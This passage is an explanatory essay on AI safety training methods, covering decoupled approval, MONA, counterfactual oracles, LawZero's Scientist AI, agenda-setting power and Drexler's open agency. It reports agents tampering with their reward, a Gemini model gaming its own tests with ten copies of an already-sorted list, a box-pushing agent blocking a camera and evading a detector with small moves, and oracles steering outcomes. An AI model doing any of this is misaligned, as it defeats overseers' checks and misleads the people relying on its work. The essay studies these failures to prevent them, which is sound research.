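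The objection applies most directly to Christiano's formula taken literally, where a program computes ratings and picks the action with the highest one. A neural network trained on ratings need not aim for high ratings, since training just makes highly rated behaviour more likely. But training also searches through possible behaviours, and if it finds a trick that earns a high rating, it will reinforce the trick.

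### Rating an action the agent didn't take

An agent can also raise its ratings by tampering with how they reach it. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number, and the agent learns to repeat actions that raise it, including those that alter the number directly. An agent that manages cloud bills might discover that its overseer rates all its actions higher after it edits the savings dashboard.

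During training, the agent could describe each action and carry it out only after a person had scored it, so that no action could corrupt its own score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from this scheme but consider it impractical, because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

In their alternative, the agent draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one and sends the other to the overseer to rate, and training uses only that rating. If the agent happens to edit the dashboard while asking about resizing a server, the inflated rating goes to resizing, so training doesn't reward the edit for inflating the rating.

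The mathematics is short. Let δ(*s*, *k*) be the honest rating of query *k* in situation *s*, and let *c* be the amount that tampering adds to it. The direction ∇log π(*k*) is the change to the network's parameters that would make *k* more likely. Training multiplies this direction by the rating that arrives, so the average update is

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)].

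The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The tampering therefore cancels out on average. The product can be split into E[*c*] and E[∇log π(*k*)] only because the agent drew the two actions independently.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game in which an avatar collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the avatar can push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback differed from the true feedback by more than a fixed amount.

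| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the blocks could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6 per cent in the last row is the rate for an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks, and the agent with separate queries matched it. The detector results suggest that penalising bad behaviour may not eliminate it. The detector caught all the tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But when the researchers trained an agent against it, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. They suggest that developers could use a detector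 to decide whether to release a system, since an agent gets no practice at evading a check that plays no part in its training.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, and the cancellation fails if it doesn't. Some actions might raise only the ratings of similar actions. For example, a message might persuade the overseer that persuasive messages are a good idea. In the game, the approval came from a network that already knew how to play. A human overseer would have to imagine the results of actions that the agent never took, which is harder than judging what happened.

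The agent still acts without a person reviewing its actions first. The overseer can answer the queries hours later, and the agent carries out its other action in the meantime.

### MONA: one step of reward, with foresight from the overseer

Most of the drop in tampering, from 78 to 18 per cent, came before the queries were separate. The approval-trained agents learned from one step at a time, so they had no reason to look for blocks to push later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) made this short-sightedness the basis of a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

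The method is aimed at reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not have wanted. Some hacks need several steps, none of which would earn the full reward alone. Suppose the cloud-bill AI first writes the company's definition of an idle server, and is then rewarded for each server it shuts down that meets the definition. If it writes "no logins in the past hour", it can shut down nearly every server, though the definition alone might look only slightly lax.

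Reinforcement learning finds such plans because it credits earlier choices for later rewards. If a choice at step 1 leads to a reward at step 5, training strengthens that choice. The three objectives below show how MONA changes this. Here *r* is the reward, *s*ᵢ is the situation at step *i*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

| Objective | What action *a* at step *i* should maximise |
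|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + E[γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … to the last step] |
| One-step | *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) |
| MONA | *r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*) |

The one-step objective keeps later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions, but by itself it gives the agent no reason to prepare for later steps. MONA therefore adds an approval reward, *r*ᴬ, to the immediate reward, *r*ᴵ. An overseer sets the approval reward by estimating how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to write a careful definition of "idle" at step 1, because the overseer rates careful definitions highly, but it gets no credit for the extra reward a lax definition would bring at step 2.

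This is close to Christiano's idea, which Farquhar and colleagues cite as a similar target. Their overseer, though, gives actual ratings during training, and it can be a person, a written formula or another model. After training, the agent can run without an overseer.

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper describes what each kind of agent has an incentive to control. It uses a causal diagram in which arrows run from actions to the situations they affect and from situations to rewards. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning all later rewards count, so the agent at step *i* has an incentive to control every situation and reward from that step to the end. In MONA, paths to later rewards still exist, but only the rewards at step *i* count, so the agent has an incentive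 to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

A MONA agent still has an incentive to make its overseer think that an action will turn out well, whether or not it will. The theorem also concerns what the objective rewards, which may differ from what a trained network does. An agent might learn a multi-step hack from its earlier training, or find one by chance because the first step happens to earn approval. Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee against either, though they consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one that training has searched for.

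### Ten easy tests

In the paper's main programming experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a short description of a problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another copy of the model scored each test on whether it was valid and correct, but not on whether the ten tests together covered the problem. The first model then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The researchers kept a separate set of good tests to check whether the programs worked.

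Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They thought this also affected what the model tried during training. They ran each method ten times. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's score could influence how the model wrote tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions were writing better code. One problem asked for a program to capitalise the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary version tested its program only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA version also tried whole sentences and single letters. Both wrote a few tests that expected the wrong answer.

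By about 500 steps, the ordinary version had found the hack. For the sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA version wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary version repeated one test ten times and wrote programs that always returned the same answer.

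The ordinary version scored higher on the training reward, but the MONA version did better on the held-out tests. The scorer did not penalize repetitive tests in either case. MONA versions sometimes wrote them too, but training did not strengthen the habit because the tests earned no extra credit for the easy program that followed. MONA prevented the hack without anyone having to notice it, which patching could not have done.

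The experiment has only two steps, and the researchers designed it to allow a hack. In another of their two-step experiments, on simulated loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to pass along information it was supposed to leave out, but MONA did not.

### The blocked camera

For longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes towards a hole in one corner of a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. The game ends when a camera detects a box falling into the hole, so the designers expect one box per game. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

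Here the researchers varied how far ahead the agent looked. They computed the approval from a policy that did the job as intended, and in some runs they added random noise to imitate a poor overseer. When the approval had no noise, an agent that looked one step ahead put one box in the hole and left the camera alone. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera.

With noisy approval, the one-step agent often failed to do the job. Letting it look a few more steps ahead helped, and even with a lot of noise the researchers could find a number of steps at which it did well without blocking the camera. They could see where the hack began in this small environment, but a developer with a large model couldn't do the same for a hack that nobody has thought of.

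Another agent started from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the proper behaviour from scratch. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from learning to block the camera.

An agent trained on a good overseer's approval can do more than copy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would collect after the agent's action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation. It can improve on the expert by choosing a better action now, even though it values the future as the expert would.

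### Where the approval comes from

An overseer could try to improve the ratings by checking what each action leads to. In the cloud example, a developer might build a copy of the company's servers, let the AI finish its plan there, and base the approval on the final bill. This brings the problem back, even though it sounds more rigorous than asking an engineer to guess.

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes in the loan experiment. After the agent's first step, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and they used the result as the approval. The agent was still trained on one step at a time, so it could not learn to coordinate with its own later steps. Instead, it learned to write its first step in a way that led the frozen copy to the high-scoring answer, and the reward hacking returned. When approval depends on the outcome, training on one step at a time is enough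 to reinforce a first step that leads to reward hacking later.

They consider approval safest when the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer then finished the job personally. This is very restrictive, since the overseer has to be able to finish the job. They expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the AI carries on, without watching what the AI does next. Having a stronger forecaster make the prediction allows more ambitious plans but adds a risk. A forecaster who expects the AI to cheat successfully may predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the first step of the cheat without knowing why the score was high. If the overseer instead watches the real outcome and rewards the action based on it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

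Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulated outcome so that an AI could not win them over with a pleasing answer that turns out badly. This protects against deception within a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues, who discuss this work, would rather use other methods for single answers and not base approval on outcomes, because hacks that stretch over many steps are harder to spot.

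The approval in the camera puzzle was perfect because the researchers knew the right answer. Real overseers do not know it, and will often use a model trained on examples instead. Heath tested this case in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026). He trained one classifier to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the hack, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

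| Training | Games with reward hacking | Games with intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that the DeepMind team released and Heath used as a reference. Only the last row is a new result. Its zero is not very reassuring, because the agent did almost nothing right either. Cheating requires blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes, and an agent that usually can't get one box into the hole has little chance of doing that.

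The pilot used roughly 1/650 of the original training, and most settings had a single run. With more training, the agent might learn the intended behaviour or find moves that the classifiers wrongly approve. Heath points out that the learned approver is itself an imperfect stand-in for what people want, with the same weaknesses that MONA was supposed to address. The pilot shows that replacing ideal approval with a simple learned version can make an agent useless, at least early in training. It is still unknown whether the agent stays honest once it becomes useful.

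### What one-step training gives up

MONA's most obvious drawback is that an agent may not learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, that top players took for a blunder. It turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating that move in advance would probably have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Go has a clear definition of winning, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when an agent manages a company's servers, a strange plan might score well because it is brilliant or because it exploits a flaw in the scoring, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

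When a mistake would do serious harm, it is reasonable to give up brilliant strategies the overseer wouldn't recognize in order to avoid bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues intended this trade for much more capable agents, not for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still catch and patch. They also warned against relying on a monitor during ordinary training, because a capable agent can learn to get past it, as the block-pushing agent did.

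A model can also still deceive its overseer within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could write honest tests and then a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The program would be rewarded in the step that produced it, so this could succeed even if later rewards didn't count towards earlier steps. Developers can make the steps smaller so that each is easier to judge, but an overseer who mistakes a bad step for a good one will still reward it.

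This matters particularly for an AI that only makes proposals, because a whole proposal may be one step. MONA would remove the incentive to loosen the definition of "idle" on Monday in order to recommend more shutdowns on Friday. But a proposal to "consolidate storage" needs no earlier preparation, and the AI gets approval for it immediately if the overseer who rates it in training is as hurried as the engineer who will read it at work.

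## Predictors with no stake in the outcome

An AI gains from writing "consolidate storage" only if its training rewards it for how readers react. A developer could remove that reward and train the AI only to predict. The engineer would ask what next month's bill would be if the company shut down forty servers, and whether the payroll would still run. The engineer would then use the answers to choose a plan.

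AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an *oracle*. An oracle has no passwords, and if its developers score it only on accuracy, pleasing people does not seem to improve its score. But people act on its predictions, which can change the outcomes it predicted.

### Predictions that make themselves true

The essay *Underspecification of Oracle AI* uses the stock market to explain why accuracy is an awkward target for an oracle. If a widely trusted oracle announces that a company's shares will rise, investors buy and the shares rise. An oracle scored on accuracy therefore does as well by causing events as by foreseeing them. If several predictions would each come true once published, the oracle scores best with the one that makes the world easiest to predict, whatever other effects that prediction has.

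The same thing can happen with a cloud bill. The AI forecasts $60,000 for next month, the finance department makes that the budget, and the teams spend it. A forecast of $45,000 might have come true in the same way, so the AI is setting the budget even though everyone thinks it is only forecasting.

Warnings have the opposite problem. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted outcome. "Payroll will fail on Friday" is useful because the engineer will read it and prevent the failure. The prediction then turns out to be wrong, so an oracle scored on its published predictions loses marks for giving a useful warning.

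### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring the oracle only when nobody sees its answer. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would try to escape, and could give at least one answer that would get people to release it.

A *counterfactual oracle* writes its answer, and then a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before people read the answer. Occasionally the draw triggers an "erasure", in which nobody reads the answer and an automatic system stores it, waits for the real outcome, and scores the oracle on how close the answer was.

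Let *F* be the quantity in question and *o* the oracle's answer, and let *I* be 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. A suitable reward is −*I*(*F* − *o*)². The oracle does best by answering with the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by persuading readers, because its reward is always zero when someone reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a company that would make a profit of 6 if the oracle made no forecast. Once people read a forecast, the profit becomes 4.2 (70 per cent of 6) plus 60 per cent of the forecast.

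| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it | Squared error, unread | Squared error, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 0 | 3.24 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 20.25 | 0 |

An oracle scored on its published forecasts would answer 10.5, the only forecast that would still be correct after people read it. The counterfactual oracle answers 6, which is what it predicts would happen if no one read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies of this kind, and its error on unread forecasts fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, but this is not a failure, because the network had learned to predict what would happen without the forecast.

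A more serious limitation is that people still have to find out the right answer when a prediction is erased. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors sometimes test it without having read the prediction. To score "the payroll will survive the shutdown", the company would occasionally have to shut down the servers without seeing the forecast. The method is better suited to share prices, which can be observed without anyone acting on the forecast. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer.

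*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the world model that the oracle plans with. People can therefore read every real answer, but the forecast depends on how well the model represents a world without that forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people already consider safe. The engineer might let it answer "plan 1", "plan 2" or "plan 3". People always read the oracle's answer, so the answer can still be self-fulfilling. Answers that are safe individually can also become unsafe in combination. If nobody is sure that a message longer than five bits is harmless, getting five bits from each of two oracles may defeat the purpose of the limit.

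### LawZero's Scientist AI

Early research on oracles was mostly about how to contain a finished superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to train a predictor that never develops goals. He and his colleagues described the idea in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the predictor, called Scientist AI.

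Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the fullest account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They think today's training produces goals that nobody specified. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and further training on people's approval rewards the model for its effect on them. They propose changing the training data and what training rewards, and putting any decision to act in separate code that people can inspect.

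Before training, a program converts every source in the data into one of two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. Such a record can be true even when the claim it reports is false. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ did state in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards.

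In the cloud example, the usage logs are measurements, but a note on the company wiki that reads "server 17 is no longer used" becomes "a former employee wrote in 2023 that server 17 is no longer used". A model trained to imitate the wiki might repeat the note, but the predictor has to explain why someone wrote it. One possible explanation is that the note was true at the time.

The predictor's output is a probability that a statement is true. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, which is the probability that follows from combining some starting assumptions (the *prior*) with all the data. Suppose a fifth of the company's quiet servers are still needed. Staff have written "no longer used" about 60 per cent of the unneeded ones and, wrongly, about 15 per cent of the needed ones. Given the note, the probability that someone needs server 17 is

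(0.2 × 0.15) / (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 6 per cent.

The logs then show a spike in activity at the end of every month. If half of the needed servers have such a spike and only 1 per cent of the unneeded ones do, the spike outweighs the note and raises the probability that the server is needed to about 76 per cent (assuming that the note and the spike are otherwise unrelated).

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for everything people have written, so a neural network approximates it. A second model, the *Explainer*, suggests hidden facts that might account for the data, such as "server 17 runs the payroll", and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. For every record of the form "someone claimed *x*", the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among its suggestions. This trains the predictor to estimate whether claims are true, as well as to predict who will make them.

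### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues also require training to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that it must not favour a predictor because of the effects of its answers. Training can penalise a predictor for giving a probability that differs from the posterior, including on questions about the future, but it can't penalise or reward anything that happens after someone reads the answer.

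The rule also covers the choice between saved versions of the network. If LawZero saved ten versions and kept the one whose users ended up with the lowest bills, it would be selecting for consequences even though no version received a reward. The rule does allow LawZero to include what happened to those users in the data for a later predictor, as ordinary records. It is less clear whether the rule covers a company that drops a predictor because customers disliked its forecasts, since this selects for consequences but isn't part of training.

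Stated mathematically, the rule requires training to work the same way when possible futures are swapped, provided they share the same past and the prior treats them as equally likely. Training that rewarded a predictor for bringing about one of these futures would break the rule, because the swap would change which predictor got the reward.

In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction affects the direction. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries there are, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. High and low cloud bills, for example, are not obviously mirror images of each other. Bengio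 and colleagues add that the mathematical version is hard to test from outside, and that its exact relation to the plain rule is still an open question.

The predictor can take its own influence into account even though training never rewards it for that influence. It treats the release of an answer as an event and estimates what would follow. The surrounding code then looks for a number that the predictor would still give after people had read it. For the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, this would be 10.5. If several numbers qualify, the code has to choose between them by a written rule that people can audit.

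This works badly for warnings. Suppose the engineer fixes the payroll only if the forecast chance of failure is above 50 per cent. The actual chance is 2 per cent if the engineer fixes it and 90 per cent otherwise, so no forecast can match the chance that results from releasing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code could then release the number that comes closest, which here is exactly 50 per cent. The engineer reads it, does nothing, and the payroll probably fails. It would be better to ask the predictor what will happen if the system releases no forecast, which it can also answer.

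### Withholding an answer

The code around the predictor checks each answer before releasing it. Someone first has to specify a harmful event *H*. The predictor then estimates the probability of *H* if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The code withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of *H* by at least a threshold α. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so a rise of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table shows invented cases with α set to 1.

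| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Released |
| 1% | 3% | 1.12 | Withheld |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.10 | Withheld |
| 40% | 60% | 0.81 | Released |

The threshold is strict about rare disasters, but it allows an answer that makes an already likely harm much more likely. A developer who wanted to prevent the case in the last row would need a lower α or an additional limit.

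The rule also assumes that saying nothing is safe, which is false when the withheld answer is a warning that a disk is about to fail. A thousand answers that each stay just under α might together pose a serious risk, so Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the total.

Developers can apply the same check to another AI's actions. If an agent tries to shut down the forty servers, the predictor can estimate the chance of harm and the code can block the command. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, presents this as a main use for the system.

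### What the safety theorem proves

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if its answers would push the total risk of *H* over the limit even with the withholding rule in place. Theorem 5.26 of their paper puts a ceiling on the probability that training has produced such a predictor, at any step:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The predictors that random initialisation could produce, before any training, can be sorted into groups with similar training error. *R* is the share of dangerous predictors in the group where that share is highest. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

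The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so nearly everything depends on whether *R* and *C* are small.

The case for a small *R* is that serious harm needs many errors that fit together. The paper's example is a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to pass 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

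Errors in a neural network are often not independent, though. A predictor that wrongly believes flattery is harmless might pass all 10,000 replies because of that one belief. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors hardly affect the training error. This is probably the weakest part of the case, because the likelihood of a dangerous predictor depends on how many separate mistakes a network has to learn, which could be far fewer than the number of bad replies.

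The argument that *C* is small depends on consequence-invariance. If no part of training steers towards dangerous predictors, training can favour them only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes it rather than proving it.

The safety case also assumes that the prior and the data are neutral, and that a perfect predictor would stay within the limit. Risk here means risk as estimated by the posterior, so if the data contain no trace of some hazard, a predictor can count as safe and still cause it.

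Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Testers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but failing to find them would prove little.

### The payroll server is out of scope

The theorem is about a predictor that develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude from it honest mistakes due to lack of data or computing power, and misuse by people. The payroll server example involves an honest mistake. If the records give no hint of what the server does, an ideal Scientist AI could report that the shutdown is probably safe, and the engineer wouldn't learn otherwise until payday. The predictor should at least be less confident than an AI that has learned to sound sure.

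The marking step exists only as a list of requirements for a program. The program would have to decide, for billions of documents, whether a table of figures is a measurement or someone's claim to have measured something, and treat it as a claim when in doubt. The formal case also requires developers to train the predictor from scratch on marked data, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people.

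A developer can still build the predictor into an agent. A short program could use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then carry out the best one. This is Tallinn's outer loop again. If the program instead shows an engineer the three best actions, it is proposal-only.

Either version brings back the problem of searching for a rater's mistakes, because the program will tend to pick plans whose harm the predictor underestimates. LawZero is now working on agents built this way, which the theorem does not cover.

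### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues answer some objections in the paper itself. One is that a capable predictor, like the stock-market oracle, might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that this would help it only if later events affected its score, and its training data are fixed before it answers anyone. Another is that most text consists of claims, so the predictor may never learn to judge plain truth outside science and mathematics. They reply that the Explainer's rule forces it to practise on every subject, but they treat this as a premise to test and promise nothing about moral truth.

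A harder objection is that a model's answers may not reflect what it has worked out internally. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's statements feed into the final probability, so an explanation that doesn't support the answer should raise the training error. They admit that this leaves out knowledge the network can't put into words. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues for a weaker guarantee, under which the predictor may withhold knowledge but its confident answers are trustworthy.

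*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the earlier proposal, argues that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe steps that include building an agent. This is close to Armstrong's argument about tools. The withholding rule would block such an answer only if the definition of *H* were broad enough and the predictor recognised the danger.

The same critic argues that nobody can learn what causes what from data without making assumptions or running experiments, so laboratories that let their AIs experiment would stay ahead. A commenter answered that some assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic thought this would produce an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. But the data can include experiments that people have already run, and in the 2026 design the surrounding code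 can look things up and use tools. The objection is stronger as a claim that AIs allowed to experiment would progress faster.

In an interview recorded in April 2026, the podcast host Robert Wiblin asked Bengio whether Scientist AI might come too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a system to match the leading models would cost billions. Bengio replied that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying was unacceptable, so the approach was worth trying even without a guarantee of success. He also expects to reuse existing network designs and much of the same training data. These are good reasons to fund the work, but they don't show that it will be ready in time.

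One commenter on the interview imagined two armies, one with an AI that advises soldiers where to aim and another with an AI that fires the gun. The second has an obvious advantage, and companies face similar commercial pressure to let AI act. Bengio's answer is to build an agent from the predictor. The commenter doubted that such an agent could match those trained directly by reinforcement learning, and no result has settled the question yet.

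### The evidence so far

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports no experiments. Armstrong and O'Rourke's test with 26 companies showed that the counterfactual scoring rule works in a toy case, where the network had no way to manipulate anyone. In an experiment that LawZero lists among its research, language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity. That result may matter for whether a model can tell it is in training, but the experiment didn't test the predictor.

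LawZero plans to train small models from scratch using its method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to retrain existing open models, which would be quicker but lose the mathematical guarantees. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction.

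## How the set of options is built and who controls it

A predictor such as LawZero's can estimate what a plan would do, but something else has to generate the plans and choose which three the engineer sees. The engineer can't choose a plan that isn't shown, so whoever assembles the options has some control over the decision, even if the engineer makes the final choice. Research on local budget votes in the 1970s shows how large this control can be.

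### The power to propose

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which officials propose a budget and residents can only say yes or no, as in many American school districts. Because only the officials can make an offer, they don't face the competition between rival candidates that economists often assumed would lead majority voting to produce the budget the median voter wanted. If residents reject the proposal, they get a fallback fixed by law, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Officials who want to spend as much as possible will ask for the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal call such a proposer the *agenda setter*. They don't assume bad motives, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that the schools need the money.

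The same reasoning works with one voter. Suppose the engineer wants to cut the company's storage by 20 per cent. She values a cut of *x* per cent at −|*x* − 20|, so a 20 per cent cut is worth 0 to her and a 30 per cent cut is worth −10. The AI's training rewarded savings, so it looks for the largest cut she will accept, and it makes only one proposal.

| What happens if she refuses | Value to her | Largest cut she accepts |
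|---|---|---|
| Storage stays as it is | −20 | 40% |
| The finance department makes its own cuts | −35 | 55% |
| She takes an independent proposal of 25% | −5 | 25% |

She is as unhappy with no cut as with a cut of 40 per cent, so if refusing leaves storage as it is, the AI can get her to accept 40 per cent, twice what she wanted (assuming she accepts when the two are equal). If the finance department has threatened to make cuts of its own, and she rates that at −35, the AI can get 55 per cent, because the alternative is worse even though her wishes are the same.

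In both cases, the proposal that is best for the AI leaves her as well off as if she had refused. Requiring her approval guarantees that she does no worse than the fallback, but it may guarantee nothing more if the AI knows the least she will accept.

A rival offer helps her much more, because once someone independent has proposed a 25 per cent cut, she will turn down anything larger. Extra plans from the same AI wouldn't have this effect, because it could offer cuts of 40, 50 and 60 per cent and she would still end up with 40. Romer and Rosenthal left competition between proposers to future work, so this last row extends their model.

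In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one, although the old bridge's condition should not affect how large a new one is worth building. They also found that voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them, because this improves the fallback. Suppose the AI may delete temporary files without approval, and these make up a tenth of all storage. If the engineer refuses the AI's proposal, she now gets a cut of 10 per cent, worth −10, so the largest cut she will accept falls from 40 to 30. Giving the AI a little autonomy over safe deletions could therefore reduce its power over the rest.

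Romer and Rosenthal wrote about public budgets, so applying their model to an AI is an inference. The model assumes that the proposer knows exactly what voters will accept and that there is only one vote. An engineer can send a plan back and ask for a cut of 20 per cent, but she has to know what to ask for. That is easy for a percentage but hard for a redesign of the company's whole system, because she may learn what is possible mainly from the AI's proposals. It is also unclear how far an agenda setter's power extends in general. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, published in 1978, reports that controlling the agenda can be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew how wide a range of circumstances this covered.

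### Separate proposers and critics

People can get rival proposals by asking several AI systems. *The Open Agency Model*, by Eric Drexler, applies this idea to large projects. People state a goal, and generative models respond with many different plans, most of which nobody will use. Other systems criticise and compare the plans and help people choose one. Further systems then carry it out in steps, each with a limited task, schedule and budget, while independent monitors check the results and suggest revisions.

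For the cloud bill, models from three developers might each write a plan. One critic could check every plan for lost backups, and another could look for servers that are busy only at the end of the month. The engineer would choose a plan, and a program with access only to the listed servers would shut them down. The plans have to be explicit because a different system will carry them out. Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans.

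The idea goes back to Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded job, rather than a single agent with its own goals. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could become very capable. Drexler later used large language models as an example of a general system that produces many possible outputs on request.

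The proposers and critics in this design are proposal-only, but other systems carry out the plan. A commenter on Drexler's post pointed out that another AI could evaluate the proposals instead of a person. A second commenter, who had assumed that people would approve each decision, withdrew some objections about speed. The diagram would look much the same after this change, but the engineer would no longer choose between the proposals.

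According to the same discussion, this approach would need perhaps 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware. That may be reasonable for a decision that could stop the payroll, but not for resizing one server. Another objection was that even if every component behaves well, the whole system will be under pressure to obtain a larger budget. This is the school superintendent problem again, and it is a reason to keep the systems that propose a project separate from those that would receive its budget.

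### Too weak, or too dangerous?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks dividing an AI into services avoids the hard problem without solving it. In his view, either the parts are too limited to do anything that matters, or one of them is intelligent enough to pose the whole alignment problem.

Drexler replies that his argument doesn't require the parts to be weak. An open agency is divided into roles, and a very capable model could fill any of them. He also thinks people underestimate what limited systems can do. Systems that excel at bounded tasks in engineering design, strategic planning and adversarial testing could help people build defences before anyone has a more dangerous AI.

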